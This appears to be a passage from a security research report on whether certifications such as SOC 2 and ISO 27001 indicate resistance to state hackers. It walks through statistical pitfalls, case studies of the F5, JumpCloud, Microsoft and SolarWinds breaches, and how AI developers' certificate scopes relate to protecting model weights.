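Some direct comparisons exist, but they are weak. In a student thesis, Pandey compared certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches. A sample of breaches leaves out the organisations that avoided one, so it cannot give a breach rate for either group. PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015* has the same problem, and PECB is a certification body with an interest in the answer. It cites 22,349 certified companies worldwide in 2013 and 1,623 more a year later, a tiny share of all companies. If 5 per cent of the firms large enough to make such a list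 were certified, and certification made no difference, there would still be a 36 per cent chance that a list of 20 included no certified firms.

In 2025, Mitch and colleagues at RAND compared American security regimes for nuclear plants, chemical sites, hospitals, payment cards and other fields. They too could not draw firm conclusions about which regimes give the most robust security, because little public data exists on how well the regulated organisations perform.

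### How a simple comparison can mislead

Certified firms tend to be larger, and larger firms attract more attacks. Suppose that 20 per cent of large uncertified firms and 2 per cent of small ones suffer a breach each year, and that a certificate halves the risk for both. If 80 per cent of certified firms are large, 8.2 per cent of certified firms will suffer a breach. If only 10 per cent of uncertified firms are large, 3.8 per cent of uncertified firms will. The certified firms look more than twice as vulnerable, even though the certificate halves the risk for a firm of either size.

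Self-selection can make certification look more effective than it is. Careful firms may be more willing to seek a certificate, and they would have had fewer breaches even without it. But some firms buy security only after a breach, which makes security spending look harmful.

Firms also differ in how many of their breaches they notice. Suppose 10 in every 100 certified firms are breached and 60 per cent of those notice, while 20 in every 100 uncertified firms are breached and 20 per cent of those notice. The records will then show six breaches per 100 certified firms and four per 100 uncertified firms, even though the certified firms were breached half as often.

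Reporting rules also make it hard to compare certified and uncertified firms. In Japan, holders of the PrivacyMark, a certificate for handling personal data, report their incidents to the scheme. JIPDEC's *2025年度 個人情報の取扱いにおける事故報告集計結果* (2026) counts 10,633 incidents from 2,021 certified firms in one year. The total includes misdelivered parcels and letters, and only about 890 of the reports, or 8 per cent, fell in the category for possible malicious intent. Uncertified firms do not report to the scheme, so the count cannot show which group is safer.

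### A seal that attracted worse websites

The best evidence that a certificate can be a bad sign comes from website "trust seals", badges meant to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, used data from the company SiteAdvisor on about half a million popular websites to compare those with and without two such seals. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address to measure how much junk mail followed, and installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to check for spyware.

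| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites with the seal | Untrustworthy share of sites without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine Privacy | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. A trustworthy site was 0.45 times as likely as an untrustworthy one to have the seal, so seeing the seal should have made visitors trust a site slightly less. Economic theory predicts this adverse selection.

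The difference persisted when Edelman adjusted for traffic and type of site. It shrank but remained significant among sites with forms or downloads, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways. The problem also seems to have grown over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 later proved untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members in January 2006. To calculate this trend, Edelman assumed that sites which behaved badly at the end of the period had always done so.

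BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, and Edelman concludes that its seal had some positive value, but the evidence is thin. Three of its members were untrustworthy. At the rate for other sites, about seven would have been, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate for BBBOnLine was negative, though not statistically significant.

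TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an earlier version of the study. It said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn the seal, that the rest had to make changes first, and that SiteAdvisor sometimes condemned sites unfairly. It added that one of the four bad sites Edelman had named was on its member list by mistake and that two more had since left. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. A few wrong entries would not erase the difference, but TRUSTe's objection to the measure was reasonable because its rules did not limit how much email a site could send.

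The threat in this study came from the certified businesses themselves, not from outsiders trying to break in. TRUSTe also relied largely on applicants' own assessments, whereas SOC 2 and ISO 27001 require an outside auditor. The result shows that adverse selection can happen in a real certification market, but it doesn't estimate how much occurs with SOC 2 or ISO 27001.

### Security tools in American hospitals

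An organisation can also own the right security tools and get little from them. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) followed more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013. They counted how many of ten security technologies, such as encryption and intrusion detection, each hospital used, and matched these counts to 938 publicly announced breaches.

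The researchers expected hospitals with more security tools to have fewer breaches and found the opposite. Each extra tool was associated with about 40 per cent higher odds of a breach at the start of the period. To check whether hospitals were buying tools in response to breaches, the researchers compared tools in one year with breaches in other years, and the results barely changed. They suggest that hospitals with more tools may have had more data worth stealing, or may have attracted hackers by advertising their security.

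The researchers then distinguished "substantive" adopters, which build security into their daily work, from "symbolic" adopters, which want to look legitimate. Among symbolic adopters, having more tools was associated with a rising risk of breaches over the years, while substantive adopters saw no significant rise. By 2013, the estimated yearly chance of a breach was about 38 percentage points higher in the symbolic group.

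The researchers, however, inferred which hospitals were symbolic adopters from a statistical model, without visiting them. The model split the hospitals into two groups by the pattern of their breaches. The researchers interpreted the group with the steeper rise as symbolic because its members tended to have features their theory predicted, such as being smaller, older and run for profit. Six of the seven predictions held, but the opposite of the seventh was true of teaching hospitals. The group was defined partly by its poor record, so that record is not independent proof that symbolic adoption causes breaches. Only 121 of 5,882 hospitals had a breach in 2013, so if the model is right, at most about 5 per cent of hospitals were symbolic adopters.

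The breach count is also rough. When a hospital chain announced a breach, the researchers counted it for every hospital in the chain. They found 515 breached hospitals, compared with 234 between 2005 and 2010 in an earlier study that used the same databases without counting chains this way.

The study did not examine certificates, and the breaches it covers include careless acts by staff as well as crime. It is relevant because an auditor can fairly easily confirm that a hospital has an intrusion detection system, but can much less easily tell whether anyone acts on the alerts.

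### Evidence that audits and basic controls help

The most convincing favourable study concerns financial audits. Auditors of American listed companies test some computer controls, because the accounts depend on them. The PCAOB, which oversees these auditors, inspects their work and sometimes finds the computer testing inadequate. Liu (2025), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, used these inspections as a natural experiment, and found that clients of auditors who improved their testing became significantly less likely to suffer data breaches. The clients had not asked for the improvement, so the result is hard to explain by careful companies choosing careful auditors. Better SOC 2 audits might well have a similar effect. However, the study measured only known data breaches, which probably include few of the thefts that a competent intelligence service managed to hide.

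Britain has more evidence about basic controls because of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate launched in 2014. It covers firewalls, secure settings, access control, malware protection and software updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation completes a self-assessment, which an assessor verifies. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing of a sample of systems, according to DSIT, Britain's technology department.

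Such, Ciholas and colleagues, in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, assessed the five controls against 200 software flaws picked at random from 10,488 recorded over two years. They studied the networks of four small and medium-sized firms: a finance company, a scientific specialist, a web developer and a hotel business. Because penetration tests might have disrupted the firms, the researchers reviewed their systems and interviewed staff instead. Two researchers independently judged whether the controls would stop an attack through each flaw.

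Of the 200 flaws, 137 affected at least one firm. The controls fully dealt with 95 of these (69 per cent), partly dealt with 40 (29 per cent) and failed against the other two. This is a good result for a cheap scheme, although it assumes that the firms apply the controls almost perfectly. The British government paid for the research.

Such and colleagues studied only remote attacks with widely available tools. They excluded insiders, phishing and advanced persistent threats, a term that usually refers to state hackers and similarly patient groups. Their results are still relevant to states, because for 38 of the 40 partly mitigated flaws, the firm had to wait for the vendor to release a fix, and a state with a stock of zero-days attacks during this wait.

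In a UK government speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, an official said that organisations certified under the scheme were 92 per cent less likely to make an insurance claim, and called this proof that the scheme works. The official attributed the figure to "recent insurance data" and did not mention any adjustment for the size or carefulness of the firms.

Self-selection could explain a lot of that difference. Suppose the certificate has no effect, careful firms make 1 claim per 100 firms each year, and careless firms make 14. If every certified firm is careful and 90 per cent of the others are careless, uncertified firms will make 12.7 claims per 100 and certified firms will make 92 per cent fewer. These assumptions are extreme, and it is more likely that the controls explain some of the difference and selection explains the rest.

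In another British case, a large wealth management company asked all of its more than 2,800 partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and then saw about 80 per cent fewer security incidents, according to the *Cyber Essentials FAQs* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Because the company asked every partner, the drop is less likely to reflect only careful firms choosing to get certified. There was no comparison group, however, so other changes over the same period may explain some of the drop.

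Both figures are mostly about ordinary crime. The scheme is aimed at "the most common online security threats", according to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme*. A firm makes an insurance claim when it notices a loss, such as a fraudulent payment or a ransomware attack that stops its work, so a spy who copies files unnoticed may never cause a claim.

### South Korea's certified companies

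South Korea has the most direct official figures on breaches at certified firms. Its ISMS certificate covers information security management, ISMS-P adds the protection of personal data, and both build on ISO 27001. The law requires large internet providers, data centres and online services with at least a million users to hold an ISMS certificate, according to Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*. The certified group is therefore weighted towards bigger targets.

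In October 2025, a lawmaker from South Korea's governing Democratic Party released science ministry figures on security breaches. Breaches at private companies had risen by more than 50 per cent as of the first half of 2025, and those at ISMS-certified companies by more than 75 per cent, according to Asia Business Daily's *ISMS Reduced to "Formal Certification"... Hacking Surges After Yoon Administration's Simplification Policy*. The national AI strategy committee's *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도 도입 로드맵* (2026) reports a smaller rise over the full year, of 26 per cent, from 1,887 incidents of all kinds in 2024 to 2,383 in 2025.

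The comparison does not show that certified firms were less safe, because it gives only growth rates and omits the number of firms in each group. An increase from four breaches to seven would also be 75 per cent. The lawmaker blamed the previous government for simplifying the certificate, but by the same figures, harm at certified companies had already grown sixteenfold before the simplification, so something else must have caused that earlier increase.

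A run of large breaches at certified companies, including the mobile operators SK Telecom and KT, mattered politically. Asia Business Daily reports that neither the certifying agency nor any audit body had faced a penalty. In December 2025, the South Korean government proposed much tougher audits. *과기정통부·개인정보위, 정보보호 및 개인정보보호 관리체계 인증 실효성 전면 강화* (2025), by the law firm Shin & Kim, compares them with earlier practice.

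| Stage | Earlier practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The firm describes its management system | It also lists all the assets in scope |
| Preliminary review | One lead auditor visits for a day | Auditors verify key items first, and run vulnerability checks and simulated attacks on ISMS-P applicants and on high-risk or recently breached ISMS firms |
| Main audit | Auditors spend five days mostly on paperwork and samples | They also watch live demonstrations on core systems |
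| Follow-up audit | One lead auditor visits for a day | More auditors join if there are serious defects |

Later that month, ministers said that firms would lose the ISMS-P certificate for serious violations such as leaking the data of more than 10 million people, according to Asia Business Daily's *ISMS-P Certification to Be Revoked for Repeated or Major Personal Data Breaches*. The full plan, published on 10 April 2026, makes ISMS-P compulsory for major holders of personal data and creates three tiers of certificate, with the strictest for companies such as telecoms operators and data centres. It also brings every asset with an external internet connection into scope, according to Digital Today's *South Korea overhauls ISMS, ISMS-P certification, adds enhanced tier*. The government scheduled the rules on monitoring and revocation for the second half of 2026, and the tiers and wider certification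 requirement for 2027.

These reforms address several weaknesses that SOC 2 and ISO 27001 share, especially narrow scope and reliance on paperwork. In *정부, 유출사고 예방 위해 ISMS·ISMS-P 인증제도 전면 개편* (2026), Shin & Kim describes technical checks that include searches for publicly known flaws, reviews of settings and source code, and simulated attacks. The published outlines do not specify how capable the simulated attacker should be.

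The reforms will also make future statistics harder to interpret. If firms lose their certificates after a serious breach, the remaining certified firms will look safer even if no firm's security has improved.

### State intrusions missing from the data

All these comparisons depend on breaches that somebody found and recorded. State intrusions are especially likely to be missing from the records because, as RAND's interviews suggested, few become public. Many official records also exist because laws require organisations to report breaches of personal data, so a victim may not have to report a state's theft of a design or a model.

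Even good records might contain too few cases to show whether certification helps. In a hypothetical group of 2,000 similar firms, half are certified, states steal secrets from ten firms a year, and one of those ten thefts becomes public. If certification halved the risk, which would be a large effect, researchers would have about three public cases among certified firms and seven among the rest after ten years. If certification made no difference, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

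## Certified organisations that state attackers breached

Too few state intrusions become public to calculate a reliable breach rate, but one well-documented case can show how a state got past a certified company's defences. A convincing case needs public evidence of which certificate the company held at the time and what it covered, which state was responsible and who identified it, and how the attackers got in.

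Each of the four cases below leaves at least one of these points open. F5's certificates are well documented, but how the attackers got in is not. JumpCloud explained how its attackers got in, but its public documents leave it unclear whether it had a current SOC 2 report. The evidence on Microsoft and SolarWinds does not concern any particular certificate. However, a government review and a lawsuit exposed their controls in unusual detail, which helps show what an audit might have found.

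An intrusion often involves several failures, and each of them can be:

- outside the audited scope, so no auditor looked at the system
- inside the scope, but beyond what the control was meant to stop
- an ordinary control failure that an audit could have found

### F5 and the product its certificates left out

F5 is an American company whose BIG-IP products direct and protect the traffic to customers' applications. On 15 October 2025, it announced that a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor" had stolen files from its network, according to The Hacker News' *F5 Breach Exposes BIG-IP Source Code* (2025). The files included part of BIG-IP's source code and details of flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed. Someone with both can search the code for new flaws and exploit the undisclosed ones before customers have a fix.

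Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reports that American and British agencies issued alerts about the theft from F5. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, blamed a state-affiliated attacker in an emergency directive, according to Lockheed Martin's *Mitigate Risk of Compromise on F5 Devices* (2025).

F5 and CISA both support attributing the breach to a state, but it is less certain which state was responsible. *F5 Security Incident*, an alert from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, mentions an attribution to a China-based espionage group. BeyondMachines' *F5 Networks Reports Major Nation-State Breach* traces this to Bloomberg, which named the group as UNC5221. The attribution to China is doubtful because it rests on press reports.

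F5 discovered the breach on 9 August 2025 and delayed telling the public at the request of the US Department of Justice. F5 described the attackers' access only as "long-term". BeyondMachines reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the attackers had access for at least 12 months.

The intruders may already have been in F5's systems in November 2024, when the company published its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2024). F5 told investors in the report that it did not believe cybersecurity threats had materially affected the company, and that it periodically hired outside experts to "assess, test, and certify components" of its security programme. F5 presumably made both statements in good faith, since it didn't yet know about the intruders.

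F5's certificates covered only some of its business. In July 2025, F5's web page *ISO 27001, ISO 27017, ISO 27018* listed Global Support and Distributed Cloud Services as certified to ISO 27001. Its page *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS)* had the same wording in May. Both pages also mentioned a SOC 2 Type 2 report. According to F5's 2026 page *SOC 2 Type II*, that report applies to Distributed Cloud, Bot Defense and Silverline.

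BIG-IP is not on either list, so a customer who read the list of covered products could have seen that these certificates provided no assurance about how F5 protected BIG-IP's source code. F5 mentions additional certifications for specific services and hardware, so BIG-IP may have had other certificates.

The theft therefore appears to belong in the first group, outside the audited scope, although part of it may have been within scope. The attackers also took files from a system where F5's staff kept internal notes, including notes about customers that could help with troubleshooting. Global Support was certified, and its staff may have used that system. F5 found no evidence that the attackers had reached its separate system for managing support cases.

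The certified cloud service also depends partly on BIG-IP. According to the 2024 annual report, the service's web application firewall, which filters out malicious traffic, uses BIG-IP's firewall engine. If the stolen code included that engine, the theft also mattered to customers of the certified service. An auditor can examine how F5 runs a cloud service without examining every place where F5 develops the code behind it.

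BeyondMachines noted that F5 had not disclosed how the attackers got in. In F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), security chief Christopher Burger wrote, "Our controls were uneven—strong in some places and not in others." He said F5 had improved the automation of its equipment inventory and software updates, and had strengthened its monitoring. These changes suggest that ordinary weaknesses may have contributed, but they don't show which one the attackers used.

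A company with uneven controls can still hold a valid certificate if auditors examine only its stronger parts. There is no evidence that F5 chose its scope to keep weaker parts out of the audit. Customers of online services often ask for SOC 2 reports, and that demand alone would be enough reason for F5 to start with its cloud products.

F5 kept its certificates after the breach and in 2026 still listed ISO 27001 for Global Support and its cloud services. The Cloud Security Alliance's public registry entry *F5 Distributed Cloud Services* shows a certification based on ISO 27001 that F5 obtained or renewed on 1 May 2026, less than nine months after it discovered the breach. The certifier did not necessarily fail, because nothing F5 disclosed shows that the attackers breached the certified cloud service.

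If the attackers were inside F5 for 12 months, its ISO 27001 certifier probably visited at least once during that time, because certifiers return every year. An auditor examining the cloud service would have had little reason to look for intruders in BIG-IP's development systems.

### JumpCloud and the tasks that ran later

JumpCloud sells software for managing employees' logins and computers. More than 200,000 organisations relied on it in 2023, so an attacker inside JumpCloud could try to send commands to many other companies' machines. In June 2023, attackers did this to a few carefully chosen customers.

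JumpCloud's security chief, Bob Phan, published an unusually detailed account of the attack, Phan (2023), in *[Security Update] June 20 Incident Details and Remediation*. The main events were:

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 June | The attackers trick a JumpCloud software engineer into downloading malicious code, which gives them a developer's access. |
| 22 June | They reach other systems and set up tasks to run at a later date. |
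| 23 June | Security tools raise an alert about the engineer's account. JumpCloud revokes access and replaces the credentials it knows are affected. |
| 27 June | One of the tasks runs. The same day, the attackers insert commands into a database, telling customers' devices to download malware. JumpCloud notices the task but sees no effect on customers. |
| 4 July | JumpCloud rebuilds the last affected system. |
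| 5 July | JumpCloud finds the inserted commands, warns the affected customers and starts replacing customers' access keys. |
| 12 July | JumpCloud tells the public. |

JumpCloud noticed the intrusion in less than three days, much faster than F5, whose attackers reportedly had access for a year. JumpCloud needed another 12 days to discover that the attackers had reached customers. It eventually found that they had targeted fewer than ten devices at fewer than five organisations, and it saw no sign that they had altered its source code.

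The attribution to North Korea is fairly strong. According to Phan (2023), in *[Security Update] Incident Details*, JumpCloud identified the country, and CrowdStrike, the security company it had hired to investigate, confirmed it. Paganini, in *Experts believe North Korea behind JumpCloud supply chain attack*, reports that another security company, SentinelOne, also linked the attack to North Korea. Experts thought the attackers were after JumpCloud's customers in the cryptocurrency industry.

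JumpCloud cut off the compromised account about a day after the attackers started moving through its systems, which would probably have satisfied an auditor testing whether the company removes access within one business day. But the attackers had already set up tasks that did not need the engineer to log in again. Prompt removal of access was not designed to stop such tasks, so the failure belongs in the second group.

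The deception of the engineer belongs there too. Companies train staff to recognise fraudulent messages, and auditors check that employees complete the training. Fewer deceptions succeed as a result of the training, but no company can expect every engineer to recognise every message a state has tailored to them.

Phan says one factor in the attack was developers' access to "static" credentials, which are passwords or keys that stay the same until someone changes them. JumpCloud started replacing them with temporary ones. It also reduced developers' default permissions and required more than one person to approve access that could affect customers' devices.

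An auditor could have found both weaknesses by asking which credentials developers could see and what those credentials allowed. But one who checked only that a manager had approved each developer's access might have found no exceptions, even if that access was far too broad.

JumpCloud probably had a current SOC 2 report during the June 2023 attack, but the report's dates are unknown. The company says in *A Safer Identity*, an undated page, that it completed a Type 2 examination of its open directory platform. If the report covered that month, JumpCloud would be a much better example than F5, because the attackers used its main platform to reach its customers.

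JumpCloud did not obtain ISO 27001 certification until November 2024, 17 months after the attack, according to its announcement (JumpCloud, 2024), which also mentions a SOC 2 Type 2 report. The breach therefore did not prevent JumpCloud from obtaining more certificates, and the work it did afterwards may have made the next audit easier to pass.

### Microsoft's seven-year-old key

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the most detailed public investigation of a state attack on a large technology company. The Board was a public-private body that the US government set up in 2022 to examine major cyber incidents. It interviewed 20 organisations and individual experts for this review, and Microsoft cooperated fully.

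In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador to China. The attackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

Microsoft described the group as based in China, and several other sources linked it to the Chinese government. The FBI and CISA found the campaign consistent with the work of a sophisticated state attacker. Google connected at least one entity tied to the group to a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies.

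When someone logs in to their email, Microsoft gives their browser a token, a digital pass that it signs with a secret key. The email service checks the signature before letting the user in. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key from 2016, so it could make its own tokens and did not need the victims' passwords.

This should have caused limited damage, but several other weaknesses made the key much more powerful:

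- **The key was still valid.** Microsoft had intended to retire it in March 2021. It replaced keys for consumer accounts by hand, and stopped doing so in 2021 after the process was linked to a major outage. No automatic alert told staff how old the keys were.
- **It opened the wrong accounts.** The key was meant only for consumer email. But Microsoft had started listing its consumer and business keys in one place without properly updating the software that distinguished between them, so business email accepted the consumer key as well.
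- **Microsoft did not recognise forged passes.** Its system accepted tokens that it had never issued. A database of genuine tokens would have let it reject the forgeries.

Together, these weaknesses gave the attackers access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023, its security staff saw unusual access to its email, and a custom alert they called "Big Yellow Taxi" went off the next day. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. British victims did not have the enhanced logs, which made it harder for investigators to check what had happened.

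The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The attackers could not have used the 2016 key to read the State Department's email in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, or if its business email service had rejected consumer keys.

Other cloud companies had stronger protections. After the 2009 attacks, Google redesigned its login system to rely as much as possible on tokens it could check against a database, and it replaced keys automatically where it could. Amazon used signing keys so narrow that each signed request could authorise only one action. Both companies had considered what a state might do with a stolen key and designed their systems to limit the damage.

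#### What an auditor might have found at Microsoft

An audit could have found the old key, since a key from 2016 should have stood out in a list of active signing keys with their creation dates. By June 2023 the key was 27 months past its planned retirement, and any system under an ISO 27001 certificate would normally have had at least two annual audits in that time.

Even then, the auditor might not have recorded a failure. Microsoft had deliberately stopped replacing the keys to avoid more outages. If managers at a certified company recorded such a decision, assessed the risk and accepted it, they could argue that their management system had worked. An auditor would need enough technical understanding to challenge their assessment of what a thief could do with the key.

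The confusion between consumer and business keys would have been much harder to find. Auditors usually check that a company approves and tests changes to its software, but do not repeat the tests. Microsoft did not know about the flaw. A specialist could have found it by signing a token with a consumer key and trying to access a business account, but neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 requires this test.

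Nobody has established how Storm-0558 stole the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer that could break encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the attackers had probably found a copy of the key in a file that a computer saved when it crashed. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of such a file, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024.

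Microsoft also suspects a connection with an earlier intrusion. It believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a 5G company, when Microsoft bought the company in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer login details for its own network, and the attackers used the device to access the network between April and August 2021. Microsoft has provided no specific evidence that they took the key at that time.

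If Microsoft's suspicion is right, the company's checks on new devices missed a state intrusion that began before the purchase. Routine checks that a laptop has security software and current updates are not designed to find such intrusions. The Board recommended that large companies look specifically for existing intrusions when they buy another business.

The Board gave seven reasons for criticising Microsoft, and none was a failed SOC 2 examination or ISO 27001 audit. The case therefore cannot show that a particular certificate gave false assurance, or whether Microsoft kept one afterwards. But the Board found weaknesses in the standards for digital identity, which cover how systems check who is logging in, and recommended revising them to consider "a threat model of advanced nation-state attackers".

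It also recommended changes to FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, including a process for special reviews after particularly serious incidents. Such a review could revisit the conclusions of an earlier assessment. A commercial certifier can conduct a similar review, but its client pays for it.

In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed another state intrusion. The attackers, whom the US government had linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, read sensitive corporate email and later reached some source code and internal systems. The Board expressed concern about this incident but did not investigate it, so its review lacks enough evidence to sort the failures into the three groups.

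### SolarWinds and the audits customers did not see

In 2020, state hackers compromised Orion, a software platform made by the American company SolarWinds. They used it to get into the systems of many public companies and government agencies, according to Covington's *Court Narrows SolarWinds Case to Company's Pre-Cyberincident Voluntary Disclosures* (2024). *SEC Faces Headwinds in SolarWinds Cybersecurity Litigation*, a summary by another law firm, McDermott Will & Emery, links the attack to Russia.

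The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown. In July 2024, a judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims but allowed one about a security statement on the company's website to proceed. SolarWinds had said there that its network monitoring, passwords and access controls were adequate. The SEC alleged that the company knew of "widespread and persistent failures" in these areas, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024).

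SolarWinds had also said that it followed the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, voluntary guidelines from the American standards institute. According to the National Law Review, the SEC cited an assessment that allegedly showed substantial areas with few or no controls. A summary distributed by Public (2024) adds that the company's access and password controls had allegedly received poor marks in internal audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on financial reporting.

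These are allegations, and the ruling does not establish that they are true. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at this stage considers whether the claims would be valid if the alleged facts were true. Weak passwords alone would not explain how the attackers got into Orion.

If the SEC was right, people who examined SolarWinds' controls found ordinary failures, but customers read a much more favourable account on the company's website. A full SOC 2 report might have given them an independent description of any exceptions.

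The attack on SolarWinds' customers came through the company's software, so a customer with excellent passwords and no old accounts left open could still have installed a version that a state had compromised. The usual review of a supplier's paperwork would probably not have revealed the malicious code.

### How the failures compare

The table sorts the main failures into the three groups. The entries for Microsoft and SolarWinds, whose certificates have not been confirmed, are based on the assumption that an auditor had the relevant system in scope. Some entries are judgements, especially where investigators do not know exactly what the attackers did.

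| Failure | Group | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| F5: attackers stole BIG-IP code | Probably outside the scope | F5 had not disclosed the way in |
| JumpCloud: attackers deceived an engineer | Beyond the control | It is unclear whether a SOC 2 report was current |
| JumpCloud: tasks ran after access was revoked | Beyond the control | Same |
| JumpCloud: developers had broad access and static credentials | Ordinary failure | An auditor might have accepted the approved access |
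| Microsoft: an old signing key remained valid | Ordinary failure | Managers might have accepted the risk formally |
| Microsoft: business email accepted a consumer key | Beyond the control | A specialist test might have found the flaw |
| Microsoft: an acquired engineer's device was already compromised | Beyond the control | The link to the stolen key is unproven |
| SolarWinds: access and password controls were weak | Ordinary failure | The SEC's allegations are not findings, and the link to the attack is unproven |
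| SolarWinds' customers: a trusted supplier's software was compromised | Beyond the control | Customers' own controls varied |

Three of the four companies had ordinary security failures, which supports the auditors' argument that careful work on basic controls can make a state's attacks harder. Microsoft would have stopped this particular attack on its email service by replacing its old key on time. Tighter limits on JumpCloud developers' access might have kept the attackers from reaching customers, or at least given the company more time to respond.

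An attacker may try another method after one attack is stopped. Almost immediately after Microsoft blocked the stolen key, it saw Storm-0558 trying to trick people into giving the group access to the same mailboxes. The group had been active for more than 20 years and had already attacked other login systems.

The table also suggests that a wider audit scope would not be enough. Including BIG-IP in F5's audits would have let an auditor examine the systems that held its source code, and might have revealed the uneven controls. But JumpCloud's attackers got around controls that were working, and finding Microsoft's email flaw would have required a difficult technical test.

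### What a single breach can disprove

F5 held ISO 27001 certificates while a state attacker was inside its network, and it confirmed that the attacker stole data. This case alone refutes the claim that companies with security certificates are safe from states, regardless of which state was responsible or how it got in.

The F5 breach does not refute the narrower claim that the systems named on a certificate are safe, because BIG-IP was not on F5's lists of certified systems and F5 did not report a breach of its certified cloud service. The JumpCloud breach would refute that claim if the company's SOC 2 report covered the affected platform in June 2023. To learn from these cases, a customer therefore needs to know the scope and dates of the certificate as well as the company's name.

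These four cases cannot show how often state attackers breach certified companies, because the sample includes only companies that were breached. They could have come from a group of 20 certified companies or 20,000.

State attackers have breached government bodies as well as companies that buy commercial certificates. In the Microsoft intrusion, they stole email from the State Department, the Commerce Department and the House of Representatives. A group based in China had earlier stolen records from the Office of Personnel Management. State Department staff detected the Microsoft intrusion, which Microsoft had missed, but they could not replace Microsoft's signing key themselves.

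## What AI developers' certificates say about weight security

OpenAI and Anthropic publish enough about their certificates for an outsider to compare the stated scopes with the places where model weights are likely to be. Both companies are frontier developers, and both hold SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the products each document covered as of 28 July 2026, and OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes the scopes in words. Anthropic has a shorter, undated help page called *What Certifications has Anthropic obtained?*

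| Document | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Type 2, on security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, for the API and ChatGPT's business products | Type 1 and Type 2 |
| ISO 27001, 2022 edition | The API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, with at least three more products on the July list | Held |
| ISO 27701, for managing privacy | The same services as ISO 27001 | Not on its list |
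| ISO 42001, for managing AI | Consumer and business products and models | Held |

Anthropic says its list of certificates covers commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. It sends users of its consumer products to another page.

A buyer would learn almost nothing from this table about which developer protects its weights better. The main difference between the two entries is a certificate for handling personal data. If one company could hold off an intelligence service for a year and the other for a week, their entries could still look the same, because both companies would be about equally likely to be certified.

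OpenAI's list also includes US government versions of ChatGPT and the API, which have FedRAMP authorisation at the Low and Moderate levels. Both levels are below the tier in RAND's SL4 benchmark.

### OpenAI's listed products and its weights

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* links the company's certificates to its weights more directly. OpenAI wrote it to meet the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework describes a security programme "aligned with ISO 27001" and "supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations" that is meant to protect critical assets, including model weights.

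The framework lists SOC 2 audits and ISO 27001 certification among the ways OpenAI validates its security controls, but does not specify which systems the auditors examined. A company can align its whole security programme with ISO 27001 and get a certificate for only part of it, so a reader cannot conclude from this list that an auditor has checked how OpenAI protects its weights.

The July list consists of products, but a model's weights exist long before any product uses them. Training a frontier model can take weeks or months, and developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so that a crash does not waste the work. Researchers test these checkpoints and train them further. Staff may use the finished model internally before the company puts it on the servers that handle customer requests.

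| Where weights may be | On OpenAI's product list? | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Servers for the API and ChatGPT Enterprise | Yes, through the product | Whether auditors tested controls on copying weights, or mainly controls on customers' data |
| Servers for consumer ChatGPT | Not for SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | Whether they share machines and administrators with the business products |
| Training clusters and stored checkpoints | Not named | Whether the audited system includes them |
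| Unreleased models in internal use | Not named | Whether anyone outside OpenAI tested the protections |
| Researchers' computers | Not named | Whether they can hold weights or download them |

The last row matters because Lisa Thiergart said in a May 2025 talk that some weights were still on developers' own hardware and laptops (Thiergart 2025, in *Security*). Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level. She did not name the developers, and she expected companies to move more of the weights into data centres.

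The scopes probably overlap partly. A server cannot run a model without its weights, so an auditor who examines access to the API's servers also examines some of the controls that protect weights. Hiring checks, two-step login and laptop security often apply to the whole company, so tests of them may also provide some evidence about research staff.

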